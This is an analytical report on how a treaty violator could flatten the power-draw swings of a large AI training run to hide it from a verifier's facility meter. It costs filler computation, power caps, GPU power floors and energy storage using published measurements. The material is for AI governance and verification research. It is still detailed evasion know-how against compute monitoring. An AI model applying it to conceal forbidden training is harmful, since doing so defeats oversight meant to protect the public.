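# What it costs a cheater to flatten the power profile of an AI training run

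## Why training makes power draw swing, and what flattening it means

Developers train the largest AI models on clusters of tens of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which work on a single job for weeks or months. In the standard method, synchronous training, every chip computes on its own share of the data, waits while all the chips exchange results, and then starts again. A chip draws far more power when it computes than when it waits. Because the chips switch together, the data center's total power draw rises and falls, often about once a second, and a meter on the building's supply can detect the swing.

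That makes the meter a possible tool for policing limits on AI training. No international agreement sets such limits yet, but several research groups have worked out how one might operate. They worry about a cheater, an operator who trains a forbidden model and disguises the training from the verifier, the outside party that checks compliance. An obvious disguise is to flatten the swing in power draw. The cost of doing so depends on how deep the swing is, how long the run lasts and how flat the result has to be.

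### Why a verifier would want its own meter

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafts a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inference, or running a finished model to answer queries, would stay legal for existing models. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains why the line is drawn between training and inference. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so training is much easier to control. States that trusted no monitoring could still switch the chips off, but they would then also lose the economic value of inference. A verifier therefore has to determine whether busy chips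 are doing training or inference.

Reading the operator's code would show whether a run is training or inference. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that code and model weights could be among the most sensitive information a government holds. They also consider coarser signs, such as power draw, but are wary of them. A cheater might make training look like inference by running it, say, 20% slower, and a state could easily tolerate that delay. The 20% was an illustration that nobody had measured at the time, but later experiments make it possible to check.

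It also matters who takes the reading, because AI chips measure their own power but report it through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, note that an operator could invent the numbers, or replay a recording of permitted work while a hidden job runs. Sensors outside the chip avoid this problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat such sensors as a separate layer of verification that inspectors could add to existing hardware, though they expect that operators could get around this layer until the technology matures.

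The facility meter, a power meter on the supply of a building or a group of racks, matters most here. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) analyses a set-up in which the verifier owns the meter, chooses its specification and seals it against tampering. The operator controls everything behind it: the jobs, their schedule, and any batteries or filters between the chips and the meter.

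Even honest copies of the operator's ordinary power logs would be a poor way to detect these swings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes rack power supplies at Meta that average their readings over one second, with a log entry every few seconds. Averaging over one second removes any swing that repeats every second.

### One iteration of synchronous training

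In each iteration, the chips process one small batch of training data. They first run the data forward through the model to get predictions, then work backward to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. These changes are called gradients. Both passes keep the arithmetic units busy, so each chip draws close to its rated power, the sustained power its maker designed it for (also called thermal design power, or TDP).

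The chips then sum or average their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, so that every copy of the model makes the same update. Until this exchange is complete, no chip can begin the next iteration, and the arithmetic units have little to do. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a chip's power can fall close to its idle level during this phase. Engineers shorten the wait by overlapping part of the exchange with computation, and the dip comes from the part they fail to overlap. Longer but rarer dips occur when the cluster stops to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model to restart from after a failure.

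The iteration cadence is the frequency at which the two phases repeat. It varies with the model, the batch size and the network. In the production trace that Choukse and colleagues analysed, most of the power fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (Hz).

One chip's power swing is trivial, but the swings add up when many chips run in step. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates the total for NVIDIA's H100, which has a rated power of 700 W and idles at about 100 W. Allowing for losses in the power supply, the 600 W difference becomes a 667 W swing in grid power, so 100,000 chips in step swing by 66.7 MW. If the same chips ran through the same cycle with unrelated timing, their ups and downs would mostly cancel, and the total swing would grow only with the square root of the number of chips, to something like 0.2 MW. Measurements on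 a smaller scale fit the in-step case. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on varying numbers of servers and found that the standard deviation of the power rose linearly with the number of servers.

Power draw changes a little less abruptly in real clusters, but not enough to hide a dip that lasts a third of a second. Ardestani and colleagues saw chips drift out of step by milliseconds even in synchronous training. Cheerla's review of the electrical evidence on data centers, *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), puts the fastest change that a facility can show to the grid at roughly 50 milliseconds, because server power supplies hold their input current steady for a cycle or two of the mains.

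Inference doesn't produce a comparable regular swing in power draw. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) note in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* that inference may run on smaller groups of synchronized servers, which makes the fluctuations smaller. Requests also constantly join and leave the queue, so the work in each step keeps changing.

### Two model iterations

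Published figures for the depth of the dip differ by a wide margin, and the cost of flattening depends heavily on it. Two model iterations bracket the range. Each lasts one second, with 65% of the time at full power and 35% in the dip. In the shallow dip the chips fall to 70% of full power, and in the deep dip to 20%. The mean draws, as fractions of the peak, are:

- shallow dip: 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.895
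- deep dip: 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.72

The shallow dip is based on *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which uses a statistical model of training power to study its effect on the grid. In the model, power demand cycles 0.5 to 1.5 times per second. Computation takes 55% to 80% of each cycle, and demand drops by 30% on average during synchronization. Ko and Zhu chose these parameters from published profiling studies because nobody had released measurements from the newest data centers.

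The deep dip comes from *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford project on rack batteries. *EasyRider* describes an 80% fall in an H100's power during communication, and estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might drop from 35 MW to 7 MW. But the largest dips in its test trace come about 22 seconds apart, so a dip that deep every second is a pessimistic assumption. It would also mean that the operator leaves a very expensive cluster almost idle for a third of the time, which any competent team would try hard to avoid. Well-tuned frontier training is probably closer to the shallow case, with the deep case as an upper bound on how hard flattening is for the cheater. Krajacic and colleagues use an intermediate cycle, a 1 Hz square wave from 50% to 100% of rated load.

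### Four ways to flatten, and four prices

A cheater can fill the dips by running useless computation (filler work) or by using a chip setting that wastes power whenever the draw would fall below a chosen level. A cheater can also cap the peaks by limiting the power each chip may draw, which slows the computation. Batteries or capacitors can store energy during the dips and release it during the peaks, so that the draw from the supply stays close to the mean. Or the cheater can change the training schedule, for example by varying the length of the iterations so that the swings no longer come at regular intervals.

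These methods place different burdens on the cheater, which fall into four categories. The energy overhead is the extra energy that flattening uses, as a share of what the run would have used anyway. Burning extra power until the dips vanish completely would add 1/0.895 − 1, or 12%, in the shallow case and 1/0.72 − 1, or 39%, in the deep one. The slowdown is the extra running time per trained token (a token is the word-sized unit of text that language models process), as a share of the normal time. Equipment is whatever the cheater has to buy and install. The training overhead is the extra training, counted in tokens and so in compute, that the model needs to reach the same quality when the altered schedule makes it learn less from each token.

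Many papers report how far throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, falls, and this figure must be converted into added training time. If throughput falls by a fraction *r*, each token takes 1/(1 − *r*) times as long. A 30% fall therefore makes each token take 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as long, an increase of 43%. The two percentages are close for small losses (a 3% fall adds 3.1% to the time), but a 50% fall doubles the length of the run. If the run also needs more tokens to learn as much, the two increases multiply. A run that takes 43% longer per token and needs 20% more tokens lasts 1.43 × 1.2 = 1.72 times as long.

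### The reference run

Percentages are easier to judge with an example. Ardestani and colleagues describe a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Each chip is rated at 1,200 W, but Meta planned to limit each to 960 W because running more chips at lower power gave more total computation from the same supply. At that limit, the chips together draw about 80 MW. (Meta later raised the limit to 1,020 W, which would bring their draw to 85 MW.) Network switches, ordinary processors, storage, cooling and conversion losses account for most of the rest of the 150 MW.

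The reference run occupies this whole cluster for 100 days. The duration is an assumption, in line with the "multiple months" that Baker and colleagues use to define large-scale use of AI chips. The run uses 83,000 chips for 2,400 hours, or about 199 million chip-hours. In the two model iterations here, "full power" means the 80 MW the chips draw at Meta's planning limit, and everything else in the building counts as a constant load.

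| Reference run | Shallow dip | Deep dip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power, peak and dip | 80 MW and 56 MW | 80 MW and 16 MW |
| Swing | 24 MW | 64 MW |
| Mean chip power | 71.6 MW | 57.6 MW |
| Chip energy over 100 days | 172 GWh | 138 GWh |

### Smoothing for the grid and smoothing to hide

Honest operators also flatten their load, and say so publicly. A regular swing of tens of megawatts can set off resonances below 1 Hz in long transmission lines, between about 1 and 2.5 Hz among neighbouring generators, and from 7 Hz upward in turbine shafts. Utilities therefore limit how fast the load may rise or fall (a ramp limit) and how strongly it may oscillate at given frequencies.

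Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, has set a limit of the second kind, which Cheerla cites. A facility's power may oscillate by up to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz and by up to 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz, with each band 0.1 Hz wide assessed separately. How far is the reference run from complying? The formula that Krajacic and colleagues give for a square-wave load splits it into pure oscillations, and the component at 1 Hz has an amplitude of

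A = (4*P*/π) × sin(π*D*),

where *P* is half the swing and *D* the share of time at full power. With *D* = 0.65, that makes 13.6 MW for the shallow dip and 36.3 MW for the deep one. If the utility's limit refers to this amplitude, an operator has to remove about a quarter of the oscillation in the first case and nearly three quarters in the second.

A steady residual swing of 10 MW would then satisfy the utility, but a verifier could still detect it. Suppose that each reading of a 140 MW load carried a random error of 0.5%, about the noise level that Kimpson and colleagues assume for illustration. Five minutes of readings at 20 per second would measure the amplitude of a perfectly regular oscillation to within about 13 kW, several hundred times less than the utility allows. The practical margin is smaller, because the rhythm of a real training run varies and other work in the building adds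 far more noise than the meter does. But while the grid limit is set in megawatts, a detector looks for a rhythm that stands out from the other fluctuations, so shrinking everything in proportion does not hide it. Dominion, a utility in Virginia, has already found such a rhythm without looking for one. According to Cheerla, a year of measurements on its network contained a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, which engineers first took for a stability problem and then traced to data center workloads.

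To hide a training run, a cheater must do more than smooth its power draw enough for the grid. The draw must also look like that of the inference the cheater has declared, which fluctuates irregularly. Complete flattening is possible in principle. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough energy store between the chips and the meter would erase any signature a passive meter could read, but they leave that case out of their model. A cheater can start from the smoothing the local utility already requires, which also provides a legitimate reason to own the equipment. The additional expense comes from reducing the remaining swing from a level the grid tolerates to one a verifier cannot detect.

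## What operators of large clusters have measured: filler work and power caps

*AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) quotes Meta's engineers on training the Llama 3 models on 24,000 H100s. Power draw jumped by tens of megawatts whenever all the chips waited for a checkpoint or an exchange of results. An early remedy was a setting called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup" in PyTorch, the software framework used for the training, which made waiting chips run dummy computations. The extra energy costs tens of millions of dollars a year at gigawatt scale, but the method requires no new equipment.

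Several operators now use more refined filler work and also cap the power of their chips. They do this to protect the grid and to get more computing out of a limited supply of power, so their reports don't cover how well either method hides a run. The reports do include slowdowns measured on real clusters and real training jobs.

### Meta's filler work

Ardestani and colleagues considered starting the filler only when a dip begins. They would have had to change PyTorch substantially or rely on power readings, which came too slowly at Meta to catch a dip in time. So they run the filler all the time and give training priority over it.

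The filler is a stream of instructions for the Tensor Cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. It uses only numbers that it generates in the chip's registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units, so it takes no cache space or memory from the training job. It also times its own instructions. If they take longer than a preset threshold, training is probably competing for the same part of the chip, and the filler stops running there. Engineers turn the system on with a single setting.

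With the filler running, a GB200 draws up to about 800 W, and training loses less than 3% of its performance. That would add at most about three days to the 100-day reference run.

The loss is small because the filler mostly uses arithmetic units that training has left idle. While the job waits for chips to exchange gradients over the network, multiplying meaningless numbers doesn't slow the exchange. Training loses time only when the filler overlaps with training's own computation, for instance when that computation resumes before the filler has stopped. A 3% loss in a one-second iteration is about 30 milliseconds of overlap. A chip at its power limit may also have to lower its clock speed to offset the power the filler draws.

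Ardestani and colleagues report that the filler "completely mitigated" the training pulses on a region-scale cluster. (The region in their paper has five buildings of about 30 MW each.) This is strong evidence that filler works at the size a frontier run needs, but weaker evidence that it can conceal one, because they weren't trying to hide the job and didn't test the result against an outside meter. They also don't say which instrument took the readings in their plot. If it was the rack power supplies, whose one-second averages don't show a once-a-second swing, the pulses that disappeared were longer ones, such as pauses for checkpoints.

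Simple arithmetic also suggests that some of the swing could remain. In the reference run, a computing chip draws 960 W. If a waiting chip draws 800 W with the filler on, the difference is 160 W, or 13 MW across 83,000 chips. Exchanging gradients uses some power on top of the filler, so the real gap is probably smaller, and it may close altogether with the shallow dip. Meta has published neither the residual swing nor the energy the filler used. If the filler removed the dips completely, the energy overhead would be the 12% or 39% already calculated for the two model iterations.

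### Firefly, the earlier system

In August 2025, nine months before Meta's account, Choukse and colleagues described Firefly, a system that watches activity counters on the chip and starts matrix multiplications when activity falls below a preset level. The multiplications can push a chip to its rated power, so Firefly should be able to fill any dip. It slows training by less than 5%.

Much of that loss comes from checking whether training has resumed. The counters show how busy the chip is but not which program is using it, so once Firefly has started its own work, it has to pause periodically to check. The counters also give reliable readings only every 100 milliseconds, while smoothing a 20 Hz swing would mean adding work every 50 milliseconds. Meta's filler avoids this problem by timing its own instructions, which may explain its lower figure. But both figures are upper limits from different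 systems, so the actual slowdowns could be about the same.

Firefly has other drawbacks. It takes up processor cores and bandwidth in the servers, which Choukse and colleagues consider very expensive. The filler and the training job share a single context on each chip, so a fault in one can bring down the other, and with tens of thousands of chips even rare faults matter. Engineers may also have to retune the system whenever the training job changes. Choukse and colleagues also point out that a cloud provider needs its customer's cooperation to run filler next to the customer's job, but a cheater who owns the cluster would not have this problem.

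Choukse and colleagues also considered filling the dips with useful, lower-priority work. This would appeal to a cheater, who could run declared inference in the dips to earn income and explain the extra power. But the system would have to save and restore the second job's state each time, which delays the smoothing and slows the main job further. Firefly therefore uses artificial work and wastes the energy. They don't say how much energy it wastes, although they expect the waste to be similar to that of the power floor built into newer NVIDIA chips. They also don't say how much the power still swings when Firefly is running.

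Reliability matters more to a cheater than to an honest operator. Jensen and colleagues object that software filler lets the power swing through whenever its detection or control fails. A utility can probably tolerate an occasional lapse of a few minutes, but a verifier who records continuously might need only those few minutes to detect the training, and many such lapses could occur in a 100-day run.

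### Reports from other operators

*Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) describes Google's method for smoothing the power draw of TPUs, its own AI processors. The compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chip, finds the points where chips synchronize and evens out the activity of the main computing units around them. In a test on a realistic workload, this reduced the power fluctuation by nearly half, with a performance loss of less than 1% and a small rise in average power.

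Halving the swing would help an honest operator a lot. In the reference run with the shallow dip, it would reduce the 1 Hz oscillation to 6.8 MW, which is within Southern Company's limit but still hundreds of times the error of the idealised meter reading. Google's low slowdown was therefore measured on a much easier task than hiding the oscillation from a meter.

Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another way to detect when filler should stop. The software repeatedly sends the chip a nearly empty, low-priority task and measures how long it takes to come back. The task takes longer when the chip is busy because it has to wait behind other work. A batch of 100 of these probes takes at most 2.5 milliseconds, so the filler can react within about 5 milliseconds. Losing 5 milliseconds in each one-second iteration would slow training by 0.5%.

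Oracle reports "minimal performance degradation" but hasn't published a measured slowdown to compare with this estimate. It illustrates the method with a synthetic workload. Each chip also needs its own high-priority processor thread, and engineers have to calibrate the thresholds for each type of machine. Still, the method makes it plausible that filler's overhead is below the 3% and 5% ceilings from Meta and Firefly.

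Commercial operators care about even these small losses. Oracle's engineers write that a 5% slowdown can be too expensive on a run that lasts hundreds of days. A state that badly wants a forbidden model would presumably accept much larger ones. Scher and Thiergart give 20% as an example of a tolerable delay.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes three methods the company developed for its Fairwater data centers: supplementary workloads, chip-enforced power thresholds, and on-site energy storage. This suggests that large operators combine filler with other methods. *Infinite scale* gives no costs for any of the three.

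### What a power cap does to a chip

A power cap reduces power swings by lowering the peaks. Meta studied caps for a different purpose, to decide how many GB200s to put into a 150 MW site before the chips were in operation. Ardestani and colleagues simulated large-scale training at several power limits, using curves of how fast the chip multiplies matrices and reads its memory at each limit.

In these projections, lowering the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W reduces a chip's power by 16.7% and its performance by 5%. At 900 W, the reductions are 25% and 12%. A run on a fixed number of chips would take 5.3% longer at 1,000 W and 13.6% longer at 900 W, so cutting the last 100 W adds more time than cutting the first 200 W.

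Basic chip physics partly explains this. The power a circuit uses for switching grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and a slower clock needs less voltage. If voltage fell in proportion to clock speed, a 5% slower clock would cut this power by 14%. Much of a training iteration, such as waiting for the network, also doesn't depend on clock speed. The GB200's memory bandwidth stays constant as the power limit falls from 1,200 W to about 1,000 W, but drops by 15% at 800 W. A mild cap therefore mainly slows the heaviest matrix multiplications, while a deeper one also slows memory access.

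Measurements support the general shape of the curve. When Meta raised the limit on its installed chips from 960 W to 1,020 W, performance improved by only 2% to 3% for 6% more power. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger, Hager and colleagues, 2026) reports similar diminishing returns in a matrix multiplication benchmark on H100s and H200s. Performance rose steeply between 200 W and 400 W, but above 500 W each additional 100 W improved it by only about 10%. The benchmark used high-precision arithmetic of the kind common in scientific computing, so it is a poor guide to exactly how much performance AI training would lose under a power cap.

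*Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Emerald AI, provides direct evidence on training. It covers 131 training runs of about half an hour each, on 8 to 32 H200s, with caps from 200 W to the rated 700 W. For each job, the researchers divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of throughput lost, then averaged the result over the different caps. The average ratio was above 1 for every job, so on average power fell by a larger percentage than throughput. For pretraining, the main phase of building a model, it was between 1.17 and 1.57. At those ratios, saving 10% of the power reduces throughput by between 6% and 9%.

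Meta's simulated ratios are much better, at 3.3 for the 1,000 W limit and 2.1 for 900 W. The two sets of figures may still be compatible, because the H200 averages include caps as low as 29% of rated power, far below the levels Meta considered, and Colangelo and colleagues warn against comparing ratios between chip generations. They also found that a mild cap does little harm because the H200 slows its computing clock and leaves its memory clock almost unchanged. But Meta's end-to-end curve is a projection, and the measured ratios suggest that a cap could reduce performance by more than Meta projects.

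How much performance a chip loses when its power is cut depends heavily on the level it starts from. In *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles*, Narayanaswamy, Patel, Karlin and colleagues (2025) tested NVIDIA's B200, a relative of the GB200 with a rated power of 1,000 W. Lowering its clock speed alone reduced performance by 10% and saved only 5% of data center power. They explain that the chip already runs at an efficient combination of voltage and clock speed, and that the rest of the system draws as much power as before. The B200 starts at about the level where Meta's curve gets steeper. NVIDIA's ready-made power profiles, which also turn down underused parts of the chip, saved the same 5% in training with a 1% loss of performance.

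### When a cap costs nothing

These losses are for a single chip. An operator with a fixed power supply cares about the output of the whole site, and there a cap can be an advantage. Ardestani and colleagues express this with a short formula, which in simplified form is

T(p) = P × f(p) / g(p),

where *P* is the power available for computing equipment, *f*(*p*) the performance of one chip at power limit *p*, and *g*(*p*) the power the site must provide per chip, including its share of the servers and the network. Total throughput *T* is highest where performance per watt is highest, which is usually below the chip's maximum power.

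In Meta's simulation, running chips at 1,000 W instead of 1,200 W raises total throughput by 9%. Each chip is 5% slower, so this implies that the same power supply supports about 15% more chips (1.15 × 0.95 = 1.09). At 900 W the gain shrinks to 6%, because each chip is 12% slower and the supply supports only about 20% more chips than at 1,200 W.

By Meta's planning figures, the 960 W limit it chose allows 86,000 chips instead of the 74,000 possible at full power, and raises total performance by about 11%. Other constraints, such as the number of network switch ports, kept the actual number of chips slightly lower. Narayanaswamy and colleagues calculate that NVIDIA's power profiles would raise the throughput of a power-limited data center by 6% to 8% for the AI applications they tested.

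The burden of a cap therefore depends on whether the operator is short of power or chips. If power is scarce and chips are available, a sensible operator sets a cap anyway, so any flattening it brings adds no burden. If chips are scarce, the operator can't add 15% more of them and has to accept the longer run. A cheater may well be short of chips, especially under an agreement that tracks chip sales or limits how many chips one site may hold. The same goes for anyone who takes over an existing cluster for a secret run, since lowering the cap doesn't provide more chips.

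### How far a cap flattens the swing

A power cap can bring the peak down towards the dip, but it has no effect during the dip, when the chip already draws less than the cap allows.

The table applies Meta's simulated figures to the two model iterations, assuming chips draw 1,200 W when they compute. Power falls to 840 W in the shallow dip and 240 W in the deep dip, whatever the cap.

| Power cap | Performance lost | Swing per chip, shallow dip | Swing per chip, deep dip |
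|---|---|---|---|
| None (1,200 W) | 0% | 360 W | 960 W |
| 1,000 W | 5% | 160 W | 760 W |
| 900 W | 12% | 60 W | 660 W |

A 900 W cap removes five sixths of the swing when the dip is shallow, but less than a third when it is deep. Even with the shallow dip, the remaining 60 W per chip adds up to 5 MW across 83,000 chips. This swing still repeats with every iteration, at a slightly slower cadence.

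Lowering the power limit would help the reference run less, because its chips already run at 960 W. Meta has already made the power reductions that slow the chips only slightly, to fit more chips into the building. Lowering the limit further to 900 W would reduce the swing from 24 MW to 19 MW with the shallow dip, and from 64 MW to 59 MW with the deep one.

To remove the shallow swing completely, the operator would have to cap the chips at 672 W, a further cut of 30%. Meta's performance curve doesn't extend that far down, but if the GB200 behaved like the H200s in Colangelo and colleagues' pretraining runs, the reference run would take roughly a quarter to a third longer. To remove the deep dip, the operator would have to cap the chips at 192 W to match the power they draw while waiting. That is 16% of their rated power, well below the lowest setting in the H200 tests, and would leave an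 expensive cluster running very slowly.

A mild cap makes more sense with filler, because it leaves a smaller gap for the filler to close. With Meta's filler holding waiting chips at 800 W, a 900 W cap would cut the difference between peak and dip from 160 W to 100 W per chip, or about 8 MW for the reference run. An 800 W cap could close the gap, but it would slow memory and reduce performance by more than the 12% that Meta projects for 900 W.

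## Power floors and ramp limits in bench tests and simulations

NVIDIA's newer chips can use hardware to fill dips in power draw, without a filler program. The operator sets a power floor, and the chip burns extra power whenever its draw would fall below that floor. According to the *Power and Thermals* chapter of its GB200 tuning guide, NVIDIA added the feature because power swings from synchronous jobs cause failures in electrical transformers and backup power supplies.

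### The settings

The GB200 has four main settings. NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, a reference for programmers, gives their units, and the manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool for managing its chips, defines most of them:

- The floor is a percentage of the maximum power of the module, which comprises the GPU, its companion processor and some smaller components. If the maximum is 1,000 W, a 50% floor keeps the draw at 500 W or above.
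- The ramp-up rate limits how fast power may climb when work begins, in watts per second.
- The ramp-down rate limits how fast power may fall when work ends.
- The ramp-down delay is the time, in milliseconds, that the chip stays at the floor after its work has stopped.

Power can move freely between the floor and the maximum, so the ramp rates matter only when a job starts or stops. The delay lets the chip distinguish a stop from an ordinary dip. If the delay is a few seconds and the dip lasts a third of a second, the chip holds power at the floor until computation resumes.

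Changing these settings requires administrator rights, which a cheater who owns the cluster has. But only NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and GB200, and later generations have the feature. A cheater with H100s would have to use filler work instead.

Choukse and colleagues consider the hardware floor much more reliable at scale than Firefly. The chip's power controller switches it on and off with very little delay, and there is no second program that could crash the training job. They don't report a slowdown, though, and in their comparison of methods they rate the floor's performance "medium", the same as Firefly's.

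They also tested the settings on GB200s with an artificial load that switched between high and low power, using a floor of 65% of rated power. The recorded power climbed at the programmed rate, stayed above the floor, held there for the delay and then ramped down. The feature therefore works on real hardware, but the floor was too low to hide much. On chips that compute at their rated power, a 65% floor would have no effect on the shallow dip, which falls to 70%, and would still leave a swing of 35% of rated power with the deep dip.

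### How much energy a floor burns

At any moment, the chip burns the difference between the floor and what the job would have drawn. The energy overhead is therefore the average shortfall below the floor, divided by the mean draw without a floor. For a square dip this is

energy overhead = *d* × (*F* − *b*) / *m*,

where *d* is the share of time in the dip, *F* the floor, *b* the draw in the dip and *m* the mean draw, with the last three as fractions of the peak. A floor at 90% of the peak then adds

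- shallow dip: 0.35 × (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.895 = 7.8%
- deep dip: 0.35 × (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.72 = 34%

With the floor at 100% of the peak, the formula gives the same 12% and 39% as before for a completely flat line.

The table converts these figures into gigawatt-hours for the reference run, whose chips peak at 80 MW. It also includes a floor at 78% of the peak, which is just high enough to reduce the 1 Hz oscillation to Southern Company's limit of 10 MW.

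| Floor, as share of peak | Residual swing | Extra energy, shallow dip | Extra energy, deep dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 17.6 MW | 3.1% (5 GWh) | 28% (39 GWh) |
| 90% | 8 MW | 7.8% (13 GWh) | 34% (47 GWh) |
| 100% | 0 MW | 11.7% (20 GWh) | 38.9% (54 GWh) |

The energy overhead is much higher for the deep dip because the chip has to make up 70% of peak power instead of 20%. The overhead is also measured as a share of the job's original energy use, which is lower when the dips are deep.

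But once the floor is above the bottom of the dip, each further percentage point adds 0.67 GWh, however deep the dip is. Going from the utility's limit to a flat line therefore takes about 15 GWh in both cases, or 9% of the run's energy with the shallow dip and 11% with the deep one. If the utility already requires smoothing and the operator does it with a floor, those 15 GWh are the extra energy needed for concealment. With the deep dip, the operator would have to use most of the energy for a flat line anyway to stay connected to the grid.

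Stopping at 90% would save some of this energy but wouldn't hide much. The remaining 8 MW swing contains a 1 Hz oscillation with an amplitude of about 4.5 MW. This amplitude is less than half of what Southern Company allows, but over 300 times the 13 kW error of the idealised meter reading.

### A simulation on one production trace

The two model iterations give overheads that differ by a factor of four, so it matters which one real training resembles. Choukse and colleagues took about 200 seconds of power readings from one large training job on H100 servers and used Microsoft's power simulator, StratoSim, to apply a floor of 90% of rated power. The floor increased energy use by 10.5%.

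This is close to the 7.8% for the shallow dip, but the dips in the trace may have been shorter and deeper, because the overhead depends on depth multiplied by length. The formula gives an overhead of 10.5% for chips that spend 35% of the time at 64% of peak power, and also for chips that spend only 13% of the time at 20%. Short, deep dips fit better with the observation by Choukse and colleagues that power can fall close to idle while chips exchange results.

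Filling the dips with a power floor takes the same amount of extra energy for both patterns, but the short, deep dips would be much harder to remove with a power cap.

The simulation raises every power reading below the floor to the floor and adds up the differences, so the 10.5% figure should be right for that job if the hardware works as specified. The result is also good evidence that flattening a real production run can take much less extra energy than the deep dip suggests.

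Applying the figure to another run is riskier. H100s don't have the feature, and a GB200 cluster has faster chips and a different network, so its dips will have a different shape. The trace covers a few minutes of one job, so it shows little about crashes and restarts. Because the simulator replays recorded power, it also can't show whether the floor slows training, for example because the extra heat forces the chips to lower their clock speed. The result also depends on how much power the chips draw between dips. If a job draws only 85% of rated power while computing, a floor at 90% burns extra energy all the time, not only during the dips.

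Jensen and colleagues measured the energy cost of burning power on physical hardware, on a very small scale. They smoothed the power of a retired server with two Titan X graphics cards, first using their prototype rack battery and then using a program that ran extra matrix multiplications. The battery used 19% less energy, so the program used about 23% more than the battery. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the program's warm-up period before the job starts. A warm-up adds substantially to the energy used in a short test but very little to that of a 100-day run, so 23% is probably too high an estimate for filling the dips alone.

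### The swing that the GB200 can't remove

The GB200 can't hold its power draw flat at its rated power. Choukse and colleagues report that the power floor can't be set above 90% of rated power. The chip can also exceed its rated power for about 50 milliseconds at a time, and the lowest available limit on these peaks is 110%. Its power draw can therefore still swing by at least 20% of rated power. They give the example of a utility that allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, a limit that these settings alone can't meet.

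The swing at the meter is probably smaller, because rack power supplies usually absorb the 50-millisecond peaks. Choukse and colleagues suggest closing the remaining gap, between 90% and 100%, with filler work like Firefly. The filler that Ardestani and colleagues describe wouldn't help, because it draws 800 W, well below the 1,080 W that a 90% floor already maintains.

A power cap might close the gap more simply. The chips in the reference run are already capped at 960 W, or 80% of their rated 1,200 W. An operator could set the floor to 80% as well, leaving only the brief peaks. This wouldn't slow training any further, and the energy overhead would be the same 11.7% or 38.9% as for a flat line.

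This works only if the chip calculates its floor from its rated power rather than the lowered cap. Choukse and colleagues describe the limit as a share of rated power, but NVIDIA's manual refers to a "ceiling" without saying whether it changes with the cap. The chip might also behave unpredictably when the two limits meet, so a cheater would have to test the combination first. If it works, the 90% maximum mainly constrains operators who run their chips at full rated power, which Meta does not do.

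Burning power also wears out the circuits that do it. The manual lists a counter, "HW Lifetime % Remaining", that tracks how much of their life is left. Choukse and colleagues say the wear depends on how often the feature is used and how much extra energy it burns. They call the expected lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but add that only real training jobs will give an accurate estimate.

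With one dip per second, the floor would engage 8.6 million times during the reference run's 100 days. A floor at 90% of peak power would make each chip burn about 160 kWh extra with the shallow dip and 570 kWh extra with the deep one. If the circuits can take five years of such use, the run would use up about a twentieth of their life, and wear would matter only to a cheater who trains one model after another on the same chips.

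### Newer chips

The GB300 relies less on burning power. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a different mechanism for each phase of a job. At the start, a power cap on the chips rises gradually. While the job runs, capacitors in the rack's power supplies absorb the short swings. At the end, when average power falls to idle levels, the power burner switches on and keeps the draw constant in case work resumes. The burner switches off instantly if work does resume, and otherwise reduces the power slowly.

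Operators can still set a power floor for active chips. NVIDIA's *新的 GB300 NVL72 功能如何为 AI 提供稳定的动力*, the Chinese edition of the same article, lists four settings: the floor for active chips, the floor for idle chips, the idle time before ramp-down, and the ramp-down rate.

The nvidia-smi manual also describes a secondary floor, which can apply while the chip is working. The primary floor takes over only when a moving average of the chip's power drops close to the secondary floor. With a low secondary floor and a long enough averaging period, the chip wouldn't burn extra power during a dip of a third of a second. This saves energy but leaves only the capacitors to smooth the once-a-second swing.

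NVIDIA expected to ship the next generation, Vera Rubin, in the second half of 2026, with six times as much energy storage per GPU and chips that monitor how full the capacitors are. NVIDIA reports that this reduces average power by about 10% compared with its earlier smoothing methods. Eliminating the 10.5% overhead in the simulation by Choukse and colleagues would reduce average power by almost the same amount, 9.5%. The match may be a coincidence, because NVIDIA doesn't describe the workload behind its figure.

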